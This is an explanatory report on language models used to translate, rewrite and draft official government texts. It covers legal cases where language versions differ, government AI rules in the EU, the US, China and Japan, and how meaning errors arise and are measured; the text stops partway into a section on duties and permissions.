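# Language models and official government texts: altered meaning, manipulation and public trust

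## What is an official text, and why can one changed word matter?

Public bodies publish laws, rules, notices and guidance, often in several languages, and many now use language models to help draft, translate and summarise these texts or rewrite them in plain language. A language model is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and then produces new text one piece at a time; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Language models can save a great deal of time, but they also make officials, translators and researchers uneasy. The software can change a policy's meaning without anyone noticing, and it can help a fraudster write a convincing fake letter from the tax office. Readers who learn of either problem may trust government notices less. Some agencies have barred language models from their computers.

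An official text is a law, rule, policy, notice or guidance that a public body issues in its own name. Examples range from a European Union regulation to a page of frequently asked questions on a health department's website. Only some official texts are legally binding, and only some language versions of a binding text, called authentic versions, have legal force. Other translations are provided only to inform readers who don't know the official language.

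### Where every version counts

Under section 18 of the *Constitution Act, 1982* (1982), the statutes of Canada's Parliament appear in English and French, and the two versions are equally authoritative. Section 13 of the *Official Languages Act* (1985) applies the same rule to bilingual regulations, orders and agreements, and even to notices and advertisements. A French notice from a Canadian ministry therefore has the same authority as the English version, even if it was translated from English.

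Switzerland has both arrangements. Article 14 of the *Publications Act* (2004) makes the German, French and Italian versions of federal enactments equally binding, and allows the authorities to add other languages, particularly English, for texts of special importance or international interest. The communications regulator ComCom says in *Law and decrees* that its English translations are for information and "have no legal force".

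The European Union has 24 official languages, and Article 55 of the Treaty on European Union makes the treaty equally authentic in all of them. No provision explicitly extends this rule to ordinary EU legislation, as Van der Jeught (2025) points out in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*. The European Court of Justice did so in its 1982 CILFIT judgment.

Treaties follow a similar principle. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and interpret treaties, every language version that the parties have authenticated has equal authority, unless they agree that one prevails. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* explains that readers must presume a term means the same in each authentic text and, where it plainly does not, reconcile the texts in light of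 the treaty's purpose. Martino's *Determining Indeterminacy* calls the result a "mere veneer of certainty", because the texts may not share a single meaning, though the rule requires readers to presume they do.

When two language versions of a legal text have equal force but differ in meaning, nobody can resolve the difference by consulting the original, because in law no version ranks as the original. Judges compare the versions and consider the rule's purpose, so a person who obeyed the version in their own language can lose.

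*The Duty to Compare Language Versions of EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) retells the case of Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch cattle farmer charged over the way he tethered his calves. He had used rope, but the Dutch version of the EU directive had the word *kettingen*, chains. In 2008 the Court of Justice looked at the German, English, French and Italian versions, found a general word for a tether in each, and held that tying a calf by any means, including rope, is tethering.

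The On Air Media case, which the Court decided in October 2025, concerned an error in the Romanian version of a 2014 EU regulation. The regulation defines which companies are "in difficulty" and therefore ineligible for certain state aid. It exempts small and medium-sized firms from one of the tests if they are less than three years old. The Romanian version had "at least three years" instead, so it exempted older firms and applied the test to newer ones. Two companies, thirteen and eighteen years old, each received a pandemic grant of 9,679 lei, about €1,945. The European Commission corrected the Romanian text in 2021, and the Romanian authorities demanded the money back the following year.

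The Court held that the correction applied from the day the regulation first came into force, more than six years earlier. It nevertheless let the companies keep their grants. The Romanian authorities had awarded the money under a scheme that the Commission had approved, and the Romanian wording, though wrong, was so clear that it gave the companies no reason to check other languages. Van der Jeught finds this hard to reconcile with the Dutch case. The objection seems reasonable, since the Dutch word for chains was also clear.

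Errors like these also occur without language models. EU institutions draft most legislation in English and translate it under heavy time pressure. According to figures that Van der Jeught quotes, 36 per cent of the consolidated versions of EU regulations (the updated texts that incorporate later changes) concern corrections, and nearly all of those corrections fix particular language versions. A fair judgement of machine-made text has to compare it with this record rather than with perfect human translation.

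A translation published only for information cannot create legal duties, but it can still mislead the people who rely on it, who may have nothing else to read. When the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004, much EU law had yet to appear in Czech in the EU's Official Journal, although the Czech finance ministry had put a translation of the customs rules online. Customs officers fined a wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under those rules. In 2007 the Court held that a state cannot enforce an EU regulation against people or companies if the EU has not officially published it in that state's language, even if they knew what was in it. The ministry's translation, however good, therefore could not make the rules enforceable against Skoma-Lux.

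### What a language model does with a text

Machine translation is much older than language models. The European Commission's *AI-based multilingual services* includes a timeline in which a rule-based system ran from 1976 to 1998. Such systems apply dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. A statistical system followed in the early 2010s and used phrases that human translators had paired in past documents. In 2017 the Commission moved to neural machine translation, in which a large network of adjustable numbers learns from example sentences and their translations. That service, eTranslation, handled 19 million pages in its first year and 891 million in 2025.

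A language model is built much like a neural translation system but can do many more tasks. A dedicated translation system learns mainly from sentences paired with their translations, while a language model learns from general text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions.

The UK Government's *AI Insights*, a guide for public servants, describes how a language model generates text. The software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that captures something of the token's meaning, and adds a marker for the token's position to keep the word order. Layers of calculation then work out how the tokens relate to one another. The result is a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

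In Spanish, *la vacuna no es* ("the vaccine is not") can be followed by *obligatoria* (compulsory), *necesaria* (necessary) or *segura* (safe). When a language model translates a sentence, the source sentence and its context should determine which word it picks, and they usually do. But the model can still pick a likely word that is wrong, and the sentence will read just as smoothly. The UK Government tells its staff that these systems produce highly plausible answers and that they "can, and do, make errors".

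Because a language model follows instructions, it can do jobs that once needed separate tools or a person. The European Commission now offers public administrations a set of tools for all four of the main ones, and the checker's task gets harder from one to the next:

- **Translating.** eTranslation turns a text into another language, and a checker can set the result beside the source line by line.
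- **Rewriting.** WebText and Accessible Text put a text into plainer words. The sentences no longer line up with the source, though every duty and exception should survive.
- **Summarising.** eSummary shortens a document. A summary has to leave things out, so the checker must judge whether a missing exception mattered.
- **Drafting.** eBriefing writes a background document from up to ten source files, and eReply suggests a formal response to a submission. A claim in the draft may have no source sentence behind it at all, and the checker has to look for fabrication, meaning content with no basis in the source or in fact.

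These tools don't all use the same technology. In 2024, the Commission's translation department introduced eBriefing and eReply, its first tools to use a language model. The Commission still describes eTranslation as neural machine translation. The trade publication Slator (2026) reported that in July 2026 the department released its own language model, trained on the EU institutions' multilingual texts.

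Another tool in the set, eReporting, sorts the reporting duties in legal acts into mandatory and non-mandatory. As Virginia's health department found, the difference between what people must do and what they should do is easy to lose.

### The Virginia vaccine notice

In January 2021, a line in the Virginia Department of Health's online FAQ about the COVID-19 vaccine read "the vaccine is not required" in English. In Spanish it read *la vacuna no es necesaria*, "the vaccine is not necessary". The department relied on Google Translate to offer its website in more than 90 languages. According to *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website*, by the Richmond television station WRIC, a member of the state's vaccination advisory group raised the alarm and *The Virginian-Pilot* broke the story. By then the wording had been up for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces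 proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*.

The English line meant that no rule obliged anyone to have the vaccine and nobody would face a penalty for refusing. The Spanish line, on its most natural reading in a page of health advice, meant that people had no medical need for it. Something can be legally optional and still needed. No law requires a person to wear a coat in January, for example, but most people in Virginia need one. The department's position was that the vaccine was optional in law and advisable for health, but a Spanish reader could conclude that the department did not think it advisable.

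A dictionary would not have caught this, because "required" in English has both senses (a passport is required at the border, water is required for life), and *necesario* in Spanish can have both too. The department relied on that overlap when its communications director, Maria Reppas, told WRIC that many Spanish speakers read the line as the department had meant it. She may well be right, but a notice to the whole public should be clear to more than "many" readers, and the department later replaced the line. The new Spanish text separates legal obligation from health advice. It says that the vaccine will not be *obligatoria*, that there are no legal penalties for refusing it, and that the department recommends getting it.

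Sabrina Moreno, a reporter, then looked into how the state was translating its vaccine information. KFF Health News' *Spanish Translation On Virginia Website Says Vaccine 'Not Necessary'*, a press round-up, lists her story under the *Richmond Times-Dispatch*; Bell's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* quotes it at length but credits the wrong newspaper. Moreno found that the department relied mainly on Google Translate and three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. Google itself cautioned medical providers against using the free tool for medical text. At the time, Latinos made up 21 per cent of Virginia's COVID-19 hospitalisations but 9 per cent of the people who had received a dose. They therefore stood to lose most from a wrong reading, but the figures cannot show that the notice put anyone off, since most Virginians could not yet get a dose.

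In 2021 Google Translate was a dedicated neural translation system, and ChatGPT was almost two years away. The Virginia notice is therefore no evidence of how often a present-day language model would make the same mistake. A model that processes the whole page, including the recommendation, has more context than a system that works largely sentence by sentence. But a language model's mistake can go unnoticed in the same way. The Spanish was fluent and each word was defensible, so only someone who could read both versions and knew what the department meant could have objected.

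The Virginia Department of Health has since hired a contractor to translate its website into eleven languages, but its *Language and Disability Access Plan* for 2025–2027 still lists guidelines on machine translation and AI as something to create.

### Three separate worries

The Virginia case was an accidental meaning change, an unintended difference between source and output that alters what a reader would believe, may do or must do. An exception can be lost, for example, or a "may" can become a "must". How much such a change matters depends on the text. In *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, Canada's federal Translation Bureau asks users to consider, before using AI, whether an error could endanger someone's health, lead to legal action or violate someone's language rights. If so, a professional translator should review the result or do the whole translation.

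In deliberate manipulation, someone wants the reader to be wrong. The Swiss Federal Tax Administration, on its *Legal Department* page, warns of emails that fraudsters send in its name, asking people to update their tax details. The warning does not mention language models, and such fraud long predates them, but the concern is that they make it cheaper and more convincing. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) lists phishing, the use of fake messages to extract information, among the older risks that AI can amplify. Organised campaigns to shift opinion on a policy are also deliberate manipulation. Better translation does not prevent any of this, because a forger can deceive readers without changing the genuine text.

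Losing control of government data and tools is a concern even when the output is accurate. An official who pastes a confidential draft into a public chatbot has given it to a company. The UK Government cautions that the provider may use whatever staff enter and may store it outside the country. Canada's Translation Bureau gives a similar warning about free online tools. Canada's own translation tool, GCtranslate, keeps its data in the country.

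Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A secure in-house tool can still change "not required" to "not necessary". An order that keeps staff off public chatbots may stop a leak, but it can't stop an outside fraudster from writing in the agency's name.

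## What have governments said they fear, and what rules have they given their staff?

The European Commission, the US and Chinese governments and Japan's Digital Agency all want officials to use language models, and each has issued rules or advice on how to do so. The fears that recur in these documents are that a model will state something false and that staff will enter secret information. Hardly anyone mentions what happened in Virginia, where each word of the translation was defensible but the meaning still changed.

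### The European Commission's rule against copying

In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the Commission set five rules for its officials, contract staff, seconded national experts and outside contractors. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* cover tools that other organisations run and anyone can use on the internet:

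1. Staff must never give such a tool personal data or any information that is not already public.
2. They should always check its answers for bias and factual error.
3. They should always check whether its output infringes copyright.
4. They must never "directly replicate" its output in public documents, "notably legally binding ones".
5. They should never rely on it for critical and time-sensitive work, because the service may be slow or unavailable.

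Rule 4 is the strictest rule on official texts in any of these governments' documents. But an official may presumably still use a machine draft after rewriting it, and the Commission did not say how much rewriting is enough. The rule also doesn't automatically apply to the Commission's own tools, which the Commission promised to assess case by case.

Judging by its position, Rule 4 seems to have begun as a way to keep other people's prose out of EU documents. It comes at the end of a passage on copyright, in which the Commission warns that a model can reproduce protected text almost word for word without crediting anyone. Rule 2 covers wrong answers. Rule 4 may also protect meaning, since an official who has to rewrite a passage also has to read it, but that looks like a side effect.

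The European Commission's research centre launched its own AI tool in mid-2023, and the Commission's general-purpose tool, GPT@EC, now serves staff across the EU institutions. The European Commission (2024) called AI "a welcome opportunity" and listed drafting and policy preparation among the tasks it could support.

Staff now use the in-house tool, GPT@EC, for public pages too. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes Statistics Explained, an online series of articles on European data. Its *Tutorial:AI guidelines* (2025) encourages contributors to write and update these articles with GPT@EC. Eurostat had tested AI only for writing, because the current version of the tool could not read data correctly. It based its list of things to check on the tool's most common mistakes. Many are matters of house style, such as British spelling, but contributors must also make sure that the sources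 are accurate and that no critical information is missing. The last check also matters outside statistics. If a summary of a benefit rule leaves out an exception for part-time workers, it will mislead them even if every remaining sentence is true.

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, complained about the European Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission response to a request for documents had revealed at least one link that came from ChatGPT. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission has "our own GPT tool" and that "there is always human oversight". This doesn't fully address the complaint, because ChatGPT is an outside tool. The ICCL also wanted the Commission to name any such tool used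 in a public document, even when staff have checked the output. None of the five rules from 2023 requires this.

The Commission revised its guidelines in July 2025. After Le Borgne requested the revision in *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, it released a staff guide and others for managers, procurement and sensitive data. Another EU body, the Intellectual Property Office, replaced its 2023 rules in June 2026. According to Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), its staff are fully responsible for anything they produce with a model. They must review the output for accuracy, bias, fabrication and copyright problems before they use it further or send it out. This requirement is broader than Rule 4 because it applies to internal texts as well as public ones. It is also less strict, because staff can apparently publish the output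 unchanged once they have checked it.

### Two American memos on translation

In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked a 2000 order requiring federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. Attorney General Pam Bondi issued guidance to agencies on 14 July, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025). She asked them to work out which programmes might serve the public better in English alone. She also said they should consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who have limited English.

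In this memo, the department warned that extensive translation beyond what the law requires could impede assimilation and strain resources. In the only line on accuracy, it wrote that an agency that considers a service in another language "mission critical" should translate the information accurately and add a note that English is the authoritative version. Bondi did not warn that software may do worse on legal and policy texts, and did not tell agencies to have a person check the translations.

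That warning came from outside the department, from Sonny Hashmi, a former official at the General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's procurement and technology. In Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025), Hashmi said that AI-assisted translation is generally less accurate for specialised material such as legal and policy documents, and asked what happens to someone who misunderstands a form's instructions and misses a benefit. Hashmi suggested that agencies could train models for this kind of language, or have people check the translations and give readers a clear way to ask questions.

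The federal government's website digital.gov already had stricter advice, which Nextgov quotes: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." The Justice Department did not comment when Nextgov asked how agencies should reduce the risks. Two years earlier, its *DOJ Language Access Plan* (2023) had called "timely and accurate communication with the public" essential to the department's mission.

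Other agencies have since followed the Justice Department in withdrawing older guidance. The translation company Dynamic Language reports in *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance* that the Department of Homeland Security rescinded its 2011 guidance for organisations that receive its funding, and that the Department of Labor dropped parts of its own rules in July 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but it cites the official notice for the Homeland Security change.

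The Executive Office of the President's April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is stricter about some translations. It sets extra rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, a person's rights, health or access to government services. Among such uses, agencies must presume that translation is high-impact when the responses are legally binding or when the exchange directly informs an agency's decision. An example would be a caseworker deciding a claim based mainly on a machine-translated letter.

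For these uses, the agency must test the tool before launch and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must then monitor the tool, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people must be able to appeal to a human reviewer. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using any high-impact tool that does not meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing.

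These safeguards are substantial, but many public notices probably fall outside them. A vaccine FAQ like Virginia's isn't binding and doesn't decide anyone's case, so the safeguards would cover a similar federal page only if the agency concluded that the translation met the general definition because of its effect on health. The Justice Department's note about English could narrow the rule further, because an agency can argue that a translation carrying the note isn't binding.

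A commentary in FedScoop, a news site on government technology, pointed out that the Justice Department never explained what "responsible use" means, and that the White House memo offers little guidance specific to translation models. It argued for testing a translation tool separately for each use. That seems right, since a tool that translates appointment reminders well may still mistranslate an eligibility rule.

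Drafting is treated even more lightly. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists first drafts of documents and communication materials, along with scheduling meetings and sorting email, among the common uses that an agency may report once for the whole organisation. An agency's public AI inventory therefore need not show which notices began as machine drafts.

### China writes for departments, Japan for system builders

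On 10 October 2025, China's internet regulator and its economic planning body jointly published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). The guidelines encourage government departments to try large AI models for thirteen kinds of work, from answering the public's questions to predicting natural disasters. One is "assisted document drafting", in which a model suggests wording, produces drafts and proofreads them, to reduce local staff's workload.

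The two bodies name a wider range of dangers than the Commission or the Justice Department does:

- **Fabrication.** Departments must guard against model "hallucinations", keep answers within the service's scope and protect the government's credibility.
- **Leaks.** Staff must keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models.
- **Attacks.** Departments must detect and block attempts to subvert the model, such as prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text that the model processes.
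- **Forbidden content.** Departments must deal with illegal, harmful and "sensitive" material, and decide which questions a model should refuse to answer.
- **Adoption for show.** They must avoid "digital formalism", which includes chasing new technology for its own sake and forcing staff to use it.

The guidance limits models to a "supportive" role and requires departments to label the models' output. For drafting documents, departments should choose only market-tested products that the developer has registered with the internet regulator. County governments should normally use the same models as the level of government above them.

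Departments must strictly enforce content review where a model serves the public or businesses, for example by answering questions or helping with paperwork, but they can choose methods to suit the case. The guidance lists manual review, automatic controls and having several models check one another, so a person may not have to read every answer. The guidance puts document drafting under office work instead, so it isn't clear whether the review rule covers a notice that an official drafts with a model and then publishes.

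The guidance doesn't mention translation, but its English version shows one of the risks of translating. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The translator, working for a research centre at Georgetown University, had to choose "safety", "security" or both each time the word appeared. The centre added a note explaining this, without which readers of the English would not know that the translator had made a choice.

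Japan's Digital Agency wrote for a different audience, the officials who bring language models into government information systems. It carried out its own technical tests before first publishing its *Guidebook for Countering Risks of Using Text-Generating AI (α Version)* (2025) in May 2024. The guidebook sorts the risks by how an agency uses a model (inside a ready-made service, for example, or through a programming interface), by task and by project stage. This is sensible for someone buying a system, because the choice of system determines much of what can go wrong later.

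The agency deliberately left risks to the people who use a service, such as deepfakes, out of the guidebook. In June 2025 it announced that it would merge the guidebook into wider guidelines on how the government buys and uses generative AI. The English web page has translation problems, giving the guidebook two different titles and in places calling the technology "generated AI". Readers can work out what the agency meant, but a similar mistake in a tax rule might be harder to spot.

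### Which fears appear, and who has to check

The table covers the documents that tell officials how to use AI in their work, so it leaves out Japan's guidebook.

| Issuer and date | Wrong content | Leaks | Manipulation | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2023 | Wrong and biased answers | Yes, the subject of Rule 1 | Bias that developers build in on purpose | Staff assess every answer and never copy output directly into public documents |
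| Executive Office of the President, April 2025 | Inaccurate or misleading output | Mostly left to other policies | Attempts to trick the AI, and output that helps people do harm | Required for high-impact uses |
| Department of Justice, July 2025 | One line asking for accuracy | No | No | None specified |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, October 2025 | Fabrication and inaccuracy | Yes | Attacks on the model | One of several ways to review public services |

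None of these four documents deals only with confidentiality. Guidance on generative AI from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), updated in October 2025, is narrower and concentrates on personal data. The White House memo, by contrast, leaves the confidentiality of the data that staff put into a model out of its definition of AI risk, and lists "inaccurate or misleading" output first among the causes of that risk.

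The word "misleading" is useful there because a text can mislead without containing a false statement. Otherwise the documents refer to facts, accuracy and hallucination, and none of the four describes a translation that turns a legal "must" into advice. Eurostat's warning about missing information comes closer to covering this case, as does the advice from Canada's Translation Bureau, which asks staff to consider how an error could affect the reader.

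A rule's wording affects what a checker looks for. A Commission official who got Virginia's Spanish line from a chatbot and followed Rule 2 would have checked it for bias and factual errors, and might well have found none. Of the advice here, only the digital.gov page calls for a competent translator, who could compare the line with the English.

Governments address manipulation less consistently. The Commission and the Chinese regulator are mainly concerned with what a developer or an attacker might do to the model. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* also covers phishing, which targets the public.

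Several bodies rely on making staff responsible for the result. The European Ombudsman, in *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office*, refers to the "well-known inaccuracies" of language models and keeps them out of decisions on complaints, though staff may use GPT@EC to summarise long documents. Staff remain fully responsible for what they produce with it, but that rule doesn't specify how much of the original they should reread to check a summary, and an official who rereads all of it saves little time. None of these documents offers evidence on whether human checks catch the errors in practice.

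### The case for using the tools more

Governments have good reasons to accept some of this risk. The Justice Department argues that AI saves money, and even people who want more safeguards agree. Amy Holmes, a consultant on data and AI, told Nextgov that AI can "save costs substantially", but that agencies need guardrails to ensure accuracy. The Chinese regulator hopes AI will reduce paperwork for local officials.

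A report by Duch Brown and others for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives some evidence that language models save staff time. It looked at GPT@JRC, the in-house tool from 2023. People used it mainly to improve texts and to learn, and they reported gains in both productivity and quality. The time they saved depended heavily on how well they wrote their instructions. These are users' own impressions, so they show that staff found the tool helpful, but not whether the resulting texts were faithful to their sources. A user who missed a changed meaning would also have reported a good result.

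Coverage seems to me the strongest argument for machine translation. The Census Bureau estimates that 8.3 per cent of people in the United States have limited English, and the office of Rep. Judy Chu, a Democrat who opposes the new policy, puts the number at more than 25.7 million. No agency could afford human translators for every page in every language these people speak. In the EU, where official multilingualism is much older, the European Ombudsman reports in *Artificial intelligence* that its office automatically uses eTranslation for every online complaint and web page.

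Michael Boyce, who used to run the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps and now works on generative AI for the civic technology group U.S. Digital Response, told Nextgov that agencies should test a translation tool and listen to users rather than switch it on and assume the result is perfect. Boyce also said that not using the tool creates other risks. A translation with a few awkward sentences may help far more people than it harms if the page would otherwise exist only in English, but the same software could leave readers worse off if it replaces a professional translation that the agency already pays for.

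Both situations arise under the Justice Department's policy. Machine translation could bring some agencies' pages to readers who had nothing in their language before. But the department wants to "minimize non-essential multilingual services", and it suggests that agencies use their savings on translation to fund research and programmes to improve people's English. The savings from AI would then not go towards more languages or better checking.

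## How does a language model change the meaning of a policy text, and how often?

A language model writes by picking likely tokens. This works well for most of a policy text, because the source sentence largely determines the wording, but less well where a legal term has a more common near-synonym.

### How a common word replaces a legal one

Take an invented rule from a city council's housing policy:

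> A tenant must report a lodger within 14 days, but is not liable for the surcharge if the lodger is a dependant.

"Dependant" is a term of art here, meaning a word with a fixed legal sense. It covers anyone whom the tenant supports financially. Suppose an official asks a language model to put the rule into plainer English. The meaning can drift in four steps:

1. The model processes the rule and begins to write. When it reaches the last word, several candidates fit the sentence, including "dependant", "relative" and "family member".
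2. The source favours "dependant". But people write about relatives far more often than about dependants, so the patterns that the model learned in training favour the other two. The instruction to use plain words does too.
3. Usually the source wins. This time the software picks "relative", which then becomes part of the context for everything after it. The next sentence may explain how to prove a family relationship.
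4. The finished text is grammatical and consistent, and nothing in it shows where the meaning changed.

A tenant whose well-paid brother moves in would now expect an exemption that the rule doesn't give, while one who supports an unrelated teenager would expect a bill.

A model can also mistranslate a word that has two opposite senses. *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) gives the example of "sanction", which can mean to approve or to penalise. The translation will read just as smoothly if the model picks the wrong sense.

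Older translation software often produced clumsy sentences when it met unfamiliar wording, which alerted readers to possible errors. Fluent output removes that warning. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), specialists graded three commercial language models on an extreme case of unfamiliar wording, the medical and philosophical Greek of the ancient physician Galen. The critical errors clustered around technical terms, such as names of body parts and diseases, that are rare or absent in the surviving literary texts. In passages full of such terms, critical errors were common even when the rest of the translation was adequate, and a reader without Greek could not have spotted them. The sample was too small to measure precisely how quality falls as terms get rarer.

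Models are trained on much more legal English than ancient medical writing, so they should make this kind of mistake less often in a housing policy. The riskiest words are probably still those with a special meaning in one field and an ordinary meaning everywhere else.

### One sentence, changed eight ways

The table shows other ways a language model can change the meaning of the same rule. Each output is fluent and mostly correct.

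| Change | Output | What a tenant would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duty becomes permission | "A tenant may report a lodger within 14 days…" | Reporting looks optional |
| Lost negation | "…but is liable for the surcharge if the lodger is a dependant" | Tenants who are exempt pay |
| Wider scope | "A resident must report a lodger…" | People who own their homes think the rule covers them |
| Narrower scope | "A tenant must report a paying lodger…" | A tenant with a non-paying lodger doesn't report |
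| Wrong term of art | "…if the lodger is a relative" | The wrong people expect the exemption |
| Omission | "A tenant must report a lodger within 14 days." | Nobody learns of the surcharge or the exemption |
| Addition | "A tenant must report a lodger in writing within 14 days…" | A tenant who reported by phone thinks it didn't count |
| Changed tone | "Don't forget to let us know about a lodger within 14 days…" | A legal deadline sounds like a friendly reminder |

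Researchers who grade translations use similar categories. The annotation guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes under-translation, where the meaning becomes too vague, from over-translation, where the translation adds detail that the source doesn't support. Replacing "tenant" with "resident" is an example of under-translation, and replacing it with "paying lodger" is an example of over-translation.

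*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) distinguishes minor errors from major ones. A minor error is worth correcting but doesn't seriously mislead anyone about the main point. A major error omits essential content, reverses a yes or no, adds unsupported content, mishandles an important term or assigns an action to the wrong party. Assigning an action to the wrong party would be a ninth row in the table, with the example "The council must report a lodger."

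By this standard, every row except tone describes a major error. Tone is also the hardest to judge, because plain-language guidance often recommends a friendlier tone, and a friendly sentence can still make a duty clear ("You must tell us within 14 days").

### Why a high score can hide a wrong word

Most tests of machine translation rely on automatic scores. The best-known, BLEU, compares the output with a human translation of the same text, called the reference. It calculates the share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also appear in the reference. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short.

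Suppose the council's rule is the reference for a translation from another language. If punctuation is ignored, the formula gives these results for three possible outputs:

| Output | BLEU, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The same sentence with "may" instead of "must" | 89 |
| The same sentence without "not" | 87 |
| "Tenants have to declare a lodger within two weeks, but do not owe the surcharge if the lodger is a dependant." | 39 |

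Only the third output, a paraphrase, is correct, but it matches the reference on just 13 of its 21 words and 5 of its 18 four-word runs. The output with "may" in place of "must" matches on 21 of 22 words and 16 of 19 four-word runs. BLEU is also meant to score a whole collection of sentences, where a single wrong "may" hardly changes the total.

*Towards English* (2026) found a related weakness in a dedicated system for translating legal English into Mizo, a language of north-east India. On real legal texts, BLEU scores were highest for passages with abbreviations (34) and names of statutes (32), which the system can copy. They were lowest for general prose and for passages with legal terms (20), where readers most need an accurate translation.

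COMET is a neural network that turns the source, the output and usually a reference into lists of numbers, and predicts the mark a human judge would give. Unlike BLEU, it can treat "two weeks" and "14 days" as equivalent. However, it can miss a change from "must report" to "may report", because the two phrases appear in very similar contexts and so tend to get similar numbers, and because one word has a limited effect on the numbers for a long sentence. The same kind of network can be used for quality estimation, which scores the output without a reference, and it can miss the same errors there.

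The best evidence on how well these scores work for law comes from Switzerland. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 pairs of matching passages from Swiss laws, Supreme Court press releases and headnotes (official summaries of the court's landmark decisions). People with law degrees marked a sample of machine translations for completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

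Of the existing scores, XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET that is also designed to locate errors, agreed most closely with the experts. Its correlation with their marks was 0.48, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. METEOR, a word-matching score like BLEU, had a correlation below 0.2. The team then gave two language models a marking scheme similar to the experts' to build its own judge, which had a correlation of 0.53.

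XCOMET also understated how much worse a weak system was. On headnotes, the experts scored MADLAD-400, a dedicated translation system, 17 points below the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while XCOMET scored it 5 points below.

No automatic score could have matched the experts perfectly, because the experts didn't fully agree with one another. Two experts marked each translation independently. They gave identical marks in almost half of cases and were less than 30 points apart in 92 per cent, though 30 points is a lot when an agency is deciding whether it can publish a text.

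### How often legal translations go wrong

The experts' marks are therefore more useful than the automatic scores. These are the averages for the four systems they assessed:

| System | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after extra training on Swiss legal translations | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B | 83.8 | 71.8 |

These marks are good, and the best went to general language models from 2024 that had no special legal training. Today's models probably do better. But a mark of 95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the sentences were right, and an average can be high even if one passage has lost a "not", because most of the others are perfect. The experts also belonged to the research team and had the official translation beside them, which an official checking a new text won't have.

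All the models did worse when translating from English than from German, French or Italian. Niklaus and colleagues suspect that the official English texts are the cause. These texts are themselves translations with no legal force, and federal translators may have taken less care over them. The lawyers on the team confirmed that the English is occasionally less precise.

*Towards English* comes closer to measuring how often meaning changes. In 230 passages with legal terms, the Mizo system replaced a term, typically "accused", with one of a different meaning in five (2.2 per cent) and dropped content in two (0.9 per cent). Far more often, in 50 passages, it left an English legal word where the human translator had used a Mizo one, which is awkward for readers but visible to them.

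At an error rate of 3 per cent per passage, a notice with 20 passages would have a 46 per cent chance of containing at least one changed term or omission, if errors fell independently. Mizo is hard for machine translation because few translated texts exist for a system to learn from, and the system tested was not a general language model. The same arithmetic applies to any system, though. To reduce the chance to 1 per cent for a 20-passage notice, a system could make such an error in only about one passage in 2,000.

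Voss reports that in 2026 the translation technology company Intento found a median of 31 errors per 1,000 words for language models, against 58 for dedicated translation systems. Intento weighted the errors by severity, so these are not simple counts, and many of the errors will be matters of style or grammar. The comparison still suggests that language models have roughly halved the rate of translation errors.

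The other, much more alarming figure comes from researchers at Alibaba, who reported in 2025 that 17 language models fabricated content in between 33 and nearly 60 per cent of translations across 11 language pairs. That can't be a normal rate for official texts, or the Swiss lawyers would have given much lower marks. Researchers often build such tests from sentences already known to cause trouble, which makes the tests useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often models fabricate content in an ordinary notice.

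Professional translators also change meaning by mistake, as the EU's many corrections to particular language versions show, but comparable figures are scarce. The EU figure counts whole documents, in up to 24 languages, and one wrong word is enough to require a correction, so it can't be compared with errors per 1,000 words.

### Duties, permissions and negation

Several teams have separately tested whether models can distinguish "must" from "may", because the difference is so important in rules. They asked models to classify rules, not translate them, so the results show whether a model can tell a duty from a permission. They are only indirect evidence of whether it would keep the distinction when rewriting a text.

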